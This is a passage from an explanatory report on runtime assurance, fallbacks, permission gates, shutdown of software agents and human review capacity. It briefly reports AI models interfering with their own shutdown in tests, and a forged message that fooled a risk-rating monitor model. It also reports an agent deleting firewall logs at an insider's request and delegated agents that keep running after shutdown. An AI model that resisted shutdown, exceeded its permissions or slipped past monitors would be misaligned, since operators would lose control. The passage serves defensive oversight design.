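Jäger and colleagues (2026) list other difficulties. Finding a valid h is an open problem for many nonlinear systems with limits on their motors or pumps. Some filters also have to solve a hard optimisation problem at every control step, and the guarantee fails if the answer comes late. Near the boundary, small fluctuations can turn the filter on and off rapidly, which wears out equipment.

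Another approach blends the two controllers' commands, giving the safe controller more weight as the limit gets closer. This makes the handover smoother, but averaging two good commands can produce a bad one. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the blended command may steer straight into the post.

### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two working systems. In one, a small neural network balanced a pendulum upright on a rotating arm, sending a new command every 4 milliseconds. The decision module calculated an instability index, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. When a push drove the index too high, the safe controller took over and brought it down to 0.1 before the network regained control.

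The switch worked, but the tests did not establish the full guarantee. The decision module checked the pendulum's current state instead of predicting the next one, so a single bad command could in theory have put the pendulum in an unrecoverable state before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, but they left out the prediction because it would have added computing time, their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

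Timing was also tight, with the slowest of 10,000 measured round trips between the two sides taking 3.976 of the available 4 milliseconds. None of the measurements overran, but if overruns are independent, they could still occur, at 95% confidence, as often as once in about 3,300 cycles, or every 13 seconds. The decision module partly covers this risk because it also checks for missing answers from the network.

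In the other system, a network drove a wheeled rover along a 20-metre corridor with two bends. A laser scanner measured distances ten times a second, and the safe side divided the area around the rover into three zones. It limited the rover's speed to 1.5 metres a second if an obstacle was in the outer zone, and to 1.0 if one was in the middle zone. It stopped the rover if an obstacle was in the inner zone, and a person had to approve the restart.

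The researchers drove the rover toward a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres a second, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the stop command came within one 100-millisecond scan. They also simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover still finished the course, and the zones limited its speed in places.

The attack exposed a gap in the reasoning, even though nothing went wrong. Nesti and colleagues had deliberately made the side zones small, because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. They considered this safe partly because the network's speed requests could never exceed 1 metre a second, but the attack raised that maximum to 2. The safety of the side zones therefore depended on a speed limit in the network, the component that the design was not supposed to trust. The study shows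 the mechanism working in individual runs but does not report how often it would fail.

### Making the fallback less cautious

A safe controller that intervenes too readily can make a system useless. Bansal and colleagues began with an earlier design in which a simple laser-based detector backs up a driving network and brakes if the network misses an obstacle. Geometry guarantees that the detector will pick up an obstacle of a given height within a certain distance. That distance sets a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the detector has no information about where the lanes are, so it also brakes for harmless objects beside the road.

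Synergistic Simplex, by Bansal and colleagues, lets the safe side use the network's lane markings. With these, the car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, eases off the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores the rest. Safety standards normally forbid a verified component from relying on an unverified one. Bansal and colleagues argue that this reliance is acceptable if the borrowed information is neither an input to nor an output of the function being guarded. A fault in obstacle detection then cannot corrupt the lane markings that the safe side uses to check it.

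They ran three designs ten times each in two simulated scenarios, 60 runs in all, and made the network miss a stationary obstacle every time:

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle near the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Earlier Simplex design | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With lane markings | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In these tests, the new design completed more routes than the earlier one without hitting the obstacle near the lane. With only ten runs, however, the true collision rate for an obstacle in the lane could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The tests also assumed working sensors and correct lane markings. If the network gets both the lanes and the obstacles wrong, the new design is riskier than the earlier one. One network produced both outputs in these experiments, so a single cause, such as glare, could plausibly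 affect both.

The design also has a link in the other direction. When the safe side finds a proposed action unsafe, it sends the planner the reason and lets it try again before intervening. In a separate simulator with a different driving system, the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. Bansal and colleagues have not tested the two links together.

### What a safe fallback leaves unprotected

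Simplex enforces only the limits that engineers build into it. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty orders that were not immediately dangerous. The orders sent it past a required checkpoint, into a restricted area or on a route that would use up its fuel. They ran each method 108 times, varying the traffic and faults.

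The car completed 44% of its missions both with no protection and with a Simplex controller that guarded against collisions. A monitor that predicted the mission's progress as well as the car's movements raised this to 73% and cut the share of runs that entered a restricted area from 31% to 15%. The Simplex controller did not account for checkpoints or fuel, so the comparison is little evidence against Simplex as a design. It does show that an operator should check what a fallback's safe set includes.

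The fallback had been active in all 30 missions that still failed, and in 24 of them the car broke a driving-safety limit. Most of the failures happened in dense traffic, where slowing down and keeping to the lane did not solve the problem. Better detection would have helped in at most nine cases, in which the monitor detected the fault late or not at all. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the car needs a stronger fallback that is better able to replan the route.

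### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over from a human pilot, has the longest operational record. It pulls an aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb et al., 2011) describes how the system takes control, flies the aircraft out of danger and returns control to the pilot. Auto GCAS resembles Simplex with the pilot as the high-performance controller. The pilot can override the system, according to Defence Blog.

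The Air Force began fitting its automatic ground collision avoidance system to F-16s in September 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, from the aircraft's maker, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the higher figure may be newer. The laboratory also says that flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that the system can prevent 98% of these. Together, these percentages imply that it could prevent about 74% of all F-16 fatalities.

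An F-16 rescue described by SOFREP, a military news site, shows how little time there can be. A student pilot did not respond as his aircraft dived. When it was at 10,800 feet, an instructor in another aircraft called for him to recover. Less than two seconds later, during another call, Auto GCAS began pulling up at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. At that rate of descent, the aircraft would have reached sea level in less than nine seconds.

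A count of rescues is good evidence in cases like this, because an unresponsive pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died. The count does not measure how often the system intervened needlessly or failed to act when it should have. Conditions also favour this fallback more than most, because engineers know how an F-16 responds to its controls, the ground does not move, and climbing away from it is nearly always safe.

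### Wrong models, needless switching and chattering

Every switching threshold depends on a model of how the process behaves. If the waterworks installs a larger pump that can raise the residual by 0.15 mg/L a minute instead of 0.1, the residual can reach 4.5 mg/L during a handover that starts at 3.0 mg/L. Nesti and colleagues set the rover's speed limits by experiment because its wheels slipped on the corridor floor, and a wet floor would require new limits. For the pendulum, they varied the model's parameters by 5% and found no states wrongly classed as recoverable, though they note that such sampling cannot prove there are none.

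A simulator can hide this kind of error if it uses the same equations as the safety analysis. Jäger and colleagues (2026) found that looking one control step ahead was enough in such a simulator. They then used a more realistic simulator to find how far ahead the robot had to look, and tests on the physical robot gave a similar result.

Like a monitor, a fallback can fail along with the controller if they share a sensor. If the flow meter at the waterworks reads twice the true flow, the fallback's fixed dose of 3.0 mg/L becomes 6.0 mg/L. If the AI controller uses the same meter, it would overdose the water too, so switching to the fallback wouldn't stop the overdose.

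Needless switching usually happens because engineers estimate the recoverable set cautiously. Including an unrecoverable state can cause an accident, so they leave out doubtful ones, and the fallback takes over earlier than necessary. In Tsai and Hariri's runs without faults, the monitor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. Looking only one step ahead gave the fewest wrong rejections, but when there were faults the monitor detected trouble too late, and only 52% of missions succeeded. Jäger and colleagues reduce needless switching by providing several safe controllers with different strengths, so the high-performance controller can continue as long as at least one of them could recover the system.

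If the same threshold triggers both the switch to the safe controller and the switch back, control can pass back and forth repeatedly. If the waterworks returned control to the AI controller as soon as the residual fell to 2.9 mg/L, and the fault were still there, the residual could be back at 3.0 within a minute. Alternating between two controllers can even make a system unstable when each controller is stable on its own. Designers prevent this with hysteresis, a stricter condition for returning than for leaving, as with the pendulum's 1 and 0.1. They can also require a dwell time, a minimum period under the safe controller. The waterworks might require both an hour with the residual below 2.0 mg/L and an operator's approval.

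### When stopping is the hazard

A safe state is one that a system can stay in without causing harm until somebody deals with the fault. Standing still is safe for a rover in a corridor, but whether it is safe for a car on a public road depends on where the car is and who needs to get past.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. The robotaxi company Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests for confirmation rose sharply, a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion. Fortune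 (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reported that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo had fewer cars than that in the city, so the number probably counts stoppages, with some cars stopping more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

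Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. Waymo's description fits the three known cases, but San Francisco told the regulator that the city's own records could not give a complete picture.

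Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable fallback for one uncertain car, but it failed here because a single event made hundreds of cars uncertain at once. Suppose 50 remote staff can each answer one request a minute. Cars hardly wait if 40 requests arrive each minute, but at 60 the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are standing in the road, and the newest faces a six-minute wait. Stopped cars can also block others that have permission to move. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company manages each car separately, according to a commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

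Waymo eventually paused its service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in stages. It has since begun giving the cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce requests in the next power cut, but perhaps not in another kind of emergency. When a storm flooded streets on 18 November 2026, Waymo reduced its fleet in advance and then paused the service, but one car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Federal standards proposed in July 2026 would require robotaxis to keep out of the way of emergency crews, according to *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026).

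### Failing safe, failing operational and degrading gracefully

Engineers use different terms for a system that stops after a fault, one that carries on as before and one that carries on with less:

| Response to a fault | Meaning | On wheels | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | The system gives up its task and enters a safe state | The rover stops for an obstacle in its inner zone | Staff close the outlet, if stored water can supply the town meanwhile |
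| Fail-operational | A spare takes over and the system continues its full task | A car with duplicate brakes and steering finishes its trip | A second dosing system keeps the residual at 0.8 mg/L |
| Graceful degradation | The system continues with reduced speed, scope or quality | The rover slows to 1.5 and then 1.0 metres a second | The fixed dose of 3.0 mg/L keeps the water safe but leaves more chlorine in it |

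NIST requires that a system can "fail safely" but does not specify which response an organisation should choose. The choice depends mainly on how long people can do without the function. A parcel robot can stand still on a quiet pavement for an hour, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying.

Fail-operational designs cost the most, because the spare has to be as capable as the original and must not share its faults. For this reason, many systems need full operation only until they can stop safely. For example, a robotaxi that loses its remote connection in an intersection could keep enough function to drive out and park by the kerb. This is harder to build than an immediate stop, since the car has to find a space and drive to it despite the fault.

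## Authorising, reviewing and stopping the actions of software agents

A software agent seldom has a fallback like the waterworks' fixed chlorine dose, because no simpler controller can undo an email to a customer or the payment of an invoice. Most safeguards therefore have to act after the agent proposes an action and before a tool carries it out.

### The path of a proposed action

Suppose the imaginary waterworks also has an agent that reorders chlorine, of which the plant uses 48 kilograms on an ordinary day. When the agent proposes an order, software outside the agent takes the proposal through five steps:

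1. **Permission rules** check the tool and its arguments, meaning the details the agent passes to the tool. The agent may order up to 500 kilograms of chlorine from two named suppliers. Larger orders need approval, and the payroll system is closed to it.
2. **Hard gates** check conditions that the call itself doesn't show. The stock reading must be less than an hour old, and no other order may be open.
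3. **Human review** follows if the rules require it.
4. **Execution** comes after a last check of the rules and gates, because something may have changed while the proposal waited.
5. **The record** stores the proposal, the versions of the rules, the result of each gate, the reviewer's decision and the outcome.

A rule that covered only the tool's name would let the agent order 5,000 kilograms, more than three months' supply, as easily as 500.

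The rules also need to cover the permissions of the person making the request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an agent that installs software patches and can write to every file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to, even though the insider's do not. Checking the insider's permissions as well as the agent's would have blocked the deletion.

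Many users cannot judge a tool from its technical name. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and uses a language model to sort the tools by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The user sets each category to "allow", "ask" or "never", and the program applies the strictest relevant rule. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the rest. Referring uncertain classifications to the user changed these figures to 11% and 7%. Yan concludes that the sorting is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

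### The Runtime Assurance Contract

A call can be within an agent's permissions even though the evidence behind it is out of date. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract, a format for policies that tie an agent's authority to current evidence. The version of September 2026, corrected in October, has this permission rule:

Permit = [decision = act] ∧ [g₁ = 1] ∧ [g₂ = 1] ∧ … ∧ [gₙ = 1]

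The symbol ∧ means "and". The policy must have chosen to act rather than verify, retry, switch to another component, ask a person, defer or stop. Each g is a mandatory gate, which returns 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure, or "unknown". Every gate must return 1, so an unknown result also blocks the action. If the stock sensor at the waterworks is offline, the agent cannot order chlorine on the assumption that stock is low, but it can try the sensor again or ask a person. A policy may leave out a gate only if it records why the gate does not apply.

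Zabolotnii lists six gates as a minimum. The last column applies them to the chlorine order:

| Gate | Condition for passing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | The policy allows the action, or a person has given the required approval | The order is under 500 kilograms, or a manager has approved it |
| Context | The information is fresh and traceable | The stock reading is less than an hour old |
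| Evidence | The record is complete and its sources are valid | The log shows which sensor gave the reading |
| Eligibility | The component is suitable for this task in its present version | Staff have tested this version of the agent on orders |
| Supervision | A qualified reviewer can respond before the deadline | A manager is on duty |
| Resolution | No earlier failure is still open | The last delivery query is settled |

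An approval covers only the version the reviewer saw. If a manager approves an order for 600 kilograms and the agent changes it to 900, the approval lapses. If no reviewer is available in time, the action must wait or stop, and silence never counts as consent under the contract. Low model confidence may reduce the agent's authority, but the agent must pass every required check however confident the model is.

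### Gates compared with a weighted score

A weighted score adds up several signs of risk and refuses the action if the total reaches a threshold. Zabolotnii takes an example from one software vendor's introductory documentation, which quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. The largest weight is 0.45. A message judged 85% likely to be a request for someone's credentials scores

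0.45 × 0.85 = 0.38

and goes through if the other two probabilities are zero. Even complete certainty would give only 0.45. The low values of the other two signals have outweighed a serious warning. Another of the vendor's guides avoids this by setting a separate threshold for each hazard.

To compare the approaches, Zabolotnii created 174 changes that a coding agent might make to files. Half were harmless controls, and the other 87 contained a fault, such as a hidden password, a link to a forbidden folder or a disabled test. The correct response was to block 63 of the faulty changes and send the other 24 to a person.

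| Rule | Admitted, of 63 to block | Admitted, of 24 to review | Refused, of 87 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, first run | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Gates, after changes to the detectors | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Score at its published settings | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Score tuned in hindsight, same changed detectors | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Permission rules on the declared path and format only | 38 | 24 | 0 |

Gates have less of an advantage than the 56 admissions suggest, because the tuned score made the same decision as the gates in every case. The signals in this study were either 0 or 1, so a signal can trigger a refusal alone only if its weight is at least as large as the threshold. With weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, the threshold must be no higher than 0.25 for every signal to be able to do this. Zabolotnii proves that the two rules then agree on every case, and that with a higher threshold they disagree whenever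 the signal with the smallest weight appears alone. Gates remove the risk of badly chosen weights, but somebody still has to choose the gates. The proof does not extend to signals that are probabilities, like those in the credential example.

The perfect result came after Zabolotnii had improved the detectors using the cases they missed, so it is weak evidence. A harder test used 124 cases written by OpenAI's Codex, which was given the policy but not the gates' code or the earlier cases. The gates admitted 35 of the 79 faulty changes. The tuned score admitted the same 35, and the score at its published settings admitted 78.

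Two of the 35 misses came from a flaw in the test set-up, and 17 were dummy passwords or weakened tests that the detectors were not designed to catch. The detectors therefore missed 16 of the 62 faults they were designed to catch, or 26%. The missed faults included passwords inside connection addresses and settings that silenced whole groups of tests.

### Why a missing detector defeats every rule

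A decision rule receives only the detectors' results, so if a faulty file and a clean one produce identical results, the rule must admit both or refuse both, whatever its weights or thresholds. For example, if no detector at the waterworks checks the delivery address, the rule cannot distinguish a chlorine order to the wrong site from a correct one. Catching the error requires a new detector that checks the address or a person who reads it.

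Attackers can also manipulate a detector. Zabolotnii cites a test by METR, an AI evaluation group, of a language model that rated each action's risk out of 10 and halted any action rated 3 or higher. A message forged to look like the user's cut the average rating of a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the rating fell below 3. Under the contract, such ratings count as evidence but cannot authorise an action.

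All the test cases are synthetic, so the miss rates do not predict how often deployed agents would cause harm. Zabolotnii also checked the rules about changing evidence on 18 hand-written sequences of events. The full contract handled all 18 as intended, while a version that accepted old approvals after the context or policy had changed handled 13. In a further synthetic test of 72 proposed actions, the contract and a separately written system with the same features both made every decision correctly. The results favour these features, including approvals that lapse, but they do not show that an organisation needs this particular contract. None of the tests measured how much refusals and delays would disrupt real work.

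### The Berkeley profile and the Stanford critique

In February 2026, Madkour, Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published a profile that extends the NIST framework to software agents. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, reports that the profile sorts agents into six levels, from L0, where a person has direct control, to L5, where the agent is fully autonomous and the user only observes. Agents at L4 and L5 need emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and role-based permissions.

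*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) uses a similar scale that names the user's role at each level, from operator at L1 through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer at L5. These levels help an organisation decide how many people it needs for oversight. They are less useful for deciding which actions need a gate, because an L2 agent with access to bank accounts can do more damage than an L5 agent that sorts photographs.

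The Berkeley profile recommends checkpoints at which a person reviews the agent's work. A checkpoint can come after a set period without supervision, a set number of calls to other software, or a request outside the agent's scope. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, published in March 2026, objects that these checkpoints come too late. An agent may search, retrieve data, delegate work and revise its output in one continuous run, and so make the important decisions before anyone reviews its work.

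This criticism of counters is fair. If a checkpoint comes after every 50 calls and the agent deletes a folder on call 12, the reviewer learns of it 38 calls later. The criticism applies less to the profile as a whole, because software can hold a request that falls outside the agent's scope before it runs. According to PPC Land, the profile also calls for checks on an agent's plan before execution, human review of high-risk actions and human approval of communications outside the organisation.

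Stanford Law School also argues that agents do not work in separate steps where a checkpoint would fit. But each tool call is a separate event, and Yan's program can hold a call until the user decides whether to allow it. Cases are harder when every call looks acceptable but the sequence causes harm, as with the calendar agent that revealed a medical appointment.

The critique's second objection, about shutdown, is stronger. The profile recommends automatic shutdown when an agent gains unauthorised access or crosses a risk threshold, with manual shutdown as a last resort. Shutdown may be partial or complete, and staff must investigate the cause before they reactivate the agent. Stanford Law School objects that an agent may already have passed tasks and access keys to other agents, which keep running after the first agent stops. Partial shutdown and the profile's advice to secure delegation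 would limit the damage, but neither gives an operator a way to find and recall tasks the agent has already delegated.

The critique promotes its author's own catalogue of 48 controls as a remedy. They include approval before sensitive actions, limits on frequency and spending, and a combined control for rollback and quarantine. These are more specific than a general instruction to provide a kill switch, but the critique gives no test results for them. The approval control also relies on somebody setting the right risk thresholds, a difficulty it shares with the profile's checkpoints.

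### Stopping an agent and its delegates

Models have interfered with their own shutdown in some tests, so the stop mechanism should be somewhere the agent cannot change it. An operator who stops the agent has to block new actions, revoke its credentials, recall delegated tasks and reverse what it has done.

**Revoking credentials.** Credentials are the keys and tokens that prove an agent's identity to other systems. *Joint agency AI guidance*, a personal blog post about the cyber agencies' advice, says that containment depends on revoking an agent's identity at once in every system it can reach. Some systems check only a token's expiry time, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. If tokens last an hour and an agent makes a call every two seconds, it could make up to 1,800 calls after the operator revokes its access. With five-minute tokens, the maximum is 150. Each agent also needs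 its own credentials, because if agents share a key, revoking it stops all of them, and the logs cannot show which one acted.

**Recalling delegated tasks.** Suppose an agent delegates to three others and each of those delegates to three more. If all 13 agents have their own credentials, revoking the first agent's credentials stops only that agent. To stop the other 12, the operator needs a register that lists each delegated task, which agent holds it and which credentials it uses. Staff or software can then work through the register, cancel tasks that have not started, revoke each delegate's access and wait for confirmation.

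Some confirmations may never arrive, particularly from an agent that another company runs, so short leases help. For example, if a delegate must renew its permission every five minutes through its parent's account, it loses access within five minutes of the parent's removal, even if nobody can contact it. The lease must also cover scheduled jobs, or an order that an agent set up for midnight could still go out after the agent is gone.

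**Rolling back changes.** The Australian government's standard for software agents calls for kill switches, rollback and a return to the last known safe state (Digital Transformation Agency, *Agentic AI addendum introduction*). Some actions can't be fully undone. For example, staff can cancel an order for chlorine, but the cancellation is a new action and may carry a fee.

Restoring an old copy can also destroy good work. If the agent altered 40 stock records at 9:00 and staff corrected six of them by 10:00, restoring the 8:59 copy also removes the corrections. To reverse changes one at a time, staff need a record of the old and new value for each. They also need to look for half-finished tasks. If the agent was stopped after cancelling a chlorine order but before placing its replacement, the plant has no delivery coming, so a named person has to take over the task.

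### How many cases people can review

An approval step works only if reviewers have time for it. Suppose two people at the waterworks review proposals from all its agents and take three minutes over each. Together they can handle 40 an hour. Queueing theory gives the average wait if proposals arrive at random, review times vary randomly around the average (following an exponential distribution) and both reviewers draw from one queue:

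W = s × ρ² ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Here s is the average review time and ρ is the share of capacity in use. At 30 proposals an hour, ρ is 0.75 and the wait is 3 × 0.5625 ÷ 0.4375, or about 4 minutes.

| Proposals an hour | Share of capacity | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 30 | 75% | 4 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 13 minutes |
| 38 | 95% | 28 minutes |
| 39 | 97.5% | 58 minutes |
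| 40 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit |

When proposals increase from 30 to 38 an hour, or by about a quarter, the wait becomes seven times as long. A manager who plans to use 95% of reviewers' time will therefore have a slow approval process even with no staff illness or agent misbehaviour. The contract's supervision gate would defer many of these actions, which is acceptable for a chlorine order when there is a week's stock in hand but not for one that must go out in ten minutes.

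At 38 cases an hour, adding a third reviewer would cut the wait from 28 minutes to about one. The wait would fall almost as far, to 1.3 minutes, if the two existing reviewers spent two minutes on each case instead of three. A manager therefore cannot tell from waiting times alone whether a reviewer has been added or reviewers are spending less time on each case.

Reviewers may also become less careful as the number of cases rises. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews and then becomes steadily less reliable, to a minimum of 20%. The simulation used 125 proposed actions, weighted towards difficult cases. When the system sent all of them to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64%. This result depends on the assumed fatigue, so it shows only that more review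 could reduce safety. In the same model, an attacker who hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones had a 40% chance of getting it approved if the system referred most routine actions to the reviewer.

### What reviewers miss

Some evidence from real reviewers supports the assumption that they tire. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. In each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

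The testers caught few of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They refused six of the 116 it let through, so requiring approval from both would still have let 110 through.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the classifier as the default, so it had a commercial interest in them. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where their own files were not at risk, which may have made them careless. The company reports that users approve 97% of requests in normal use, but this is weaker evidence of carelessness because most of those requests are probably safe. Anthropic still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

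*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on the code fell by 22% from reviewers' first tenth of reviews to their last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. However, the agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and do not claim to have established the cause.

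Reviewers can also miss a fault while paying attention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes made errors. The participants readily noticed faulty work when a check visibly failed, but when the checks passed despite a defect, participants often missed it and remained highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others misread evidence of it. A test that would expose the fault is therefore a much better safeguard than a reviewer's confidence.

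Users who set their own rules in advance still allowed most of the unrequested actions in Yan's experiment with 113 people outside the software industry. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Those who reviewed each action individually blocked 60% of the unrequested actions, while those who first wrote standing rules blocked 40%. The second group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

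Some participants may have wanted a lounge pass, so an unrequested action was not always harmful. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group after random assignment ended. The clearest finding is that a standing rule saves attention only if it makes the decision, and most people preferred to postpone deciding.

### Choosing what people review

Official and industry advice increasingly favours fewer reviews. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants only higher-impact or uncertain actions to reach a reviewer, and that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core weakness. The selection of cases then becomes critical, because no person will see an action that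 no detector marks as risky. Rules based on consequences, such as "every payment above $1,000", are therefore a useful backstop to a model's judgement of risk.

The request also has to contain the information the reviewer needs to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. A typical request shows a command such as "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but can run any code in that file. A better request would list the files that the command will change or delete. For the chlorine order, it would show the quantity, the current stock and how many days the delivery will last.

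Users may review a plan more carefully than they review each command. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents but only 3% of individual requests. The gap doesn't prove that users are more careful with plans, because plans may contain more to disagree with. Approval of a plan has to lapse if the agent departs from it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating reviewers between tasks, having them regularly do the work without AI, and excluding anyone who benefits from an approval. Regular practice without AI addresses a risk described in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), that overseers may eventually lose the knowledge they need to judge an agent's output.

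An organisation can test whether its approval step works by planting bad proposals among the real ones, as Anthropic did in its study. The software must block a planted action even if the reviewer approves it, and reviewers must not be able to recognise the tests. If the waterworks planted 20 faulty orders over a few months and its reviewers caught every one, it could state with 95% confidence that they catch at least 86% of faults like those. If they caught only three, the approval step would be providing very little protection.

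## Making the assurance case and keeping it current

Before an autonomous system goes into service, someone such as a plant manager, regulator or customer has to decide whether its tests, monitors, fallbacks and approval steps make it safe enough. That person often had no part in the engineering. An assurance case gives them a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. When the argument concerns safety, engineers usually call it a safety case.

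### The parts of a case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the fallback takes control within one minute". Evidence establishes facts relevant to the claim, such as the times from 60 drills. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, it has to explain why drills on quiet weekday mornings are a good guide to how the fallback will perform during a storm at night.

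The case also includes a context and assumptions, which limit what it covers. The context gives the system's version, location and operating conditions. Assumptions are statements the engineers rely on without proving, for example that river water contains no chlorine before dosing.

An assurance case must link every claim to evidence, so an unsupported claim is easy to spot. A file of test results contains only the evidence, and a manager could read 500 passed tests without learning which hazard each one addresses or whether some hazard has no test. Engineers often draw an assurance case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the ends of the branches.

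Safety cases came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers specify a design and then keep it fixed. Lee and colleagues explain why AI systems fit this tradition badly. Developers often discover what a large model can do only after they have trained it. Suppliers may update a model without telling the organisations that use it. Testers may also have no correct answers to compare with the output. Developers then tend to argue that the system is no worse than the person or program it replaces, but this argument is weak if nobody assessed how well that person or program performed.

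### A short case for the chlorine controller

The imaginary waterworks has an easier task, because its AI controller has one numerical output and the plant decides when to update it. The top claim could be:

> Whenever the plant is inside its operating envelope, version 3 of the AI controller, together with its dose cap, monitors and fallback, keeps the chlorine residual in water entering the network between 0.2 and 4.0 mg/L.

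The engineers divide this into three subclaims, covering too much chlorine, too little, and a failure of the controller itself.

| Subclaim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No fault in the controller can raise the residual above 4.0 mg/L | The residual cannot exceed the dose, and a separate device caps the dose at 3.5 mg/L | Tests of the cap at several flows; calibration records for the pump and flow meter |
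| The controller keeps the residual above 0.2 mg/L when chlorine demand rises | A sensor at the inlet detects organic matter before the water enters the tank | Simulated storms; replays of recorded storms; hand-measured residuals from storms during the trial period |
| If the controller fails, the fallback keeps the residual between 0.2 and 4.0 mg/L | A monitor detects the failure and the pump switches to a fixed dose of 3.0 mg/L | Detection of all 59 artificial faults in a test; timed drills |

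Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a challenge that would make a claim false or leave it without support. A reviewer who compares the fallback with the operating envelope will find one here. The envelope allows a chlorine demand of up to 3.0 mg/L, which is also the fallback's entire dose. If the controller fails in a storm when demand is 2.9 mg/L, the residual will be

3.0 − 2.9 = 0.1 mg/L

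which is below the legal minimum. Every test in the table could still pass, because the monitor would detect the failure and the pump would switch on time. The mistake is in the argument. The engineers showed that the fallback works at ordinary levels of demand and then claimed that it works throughout the envelope.

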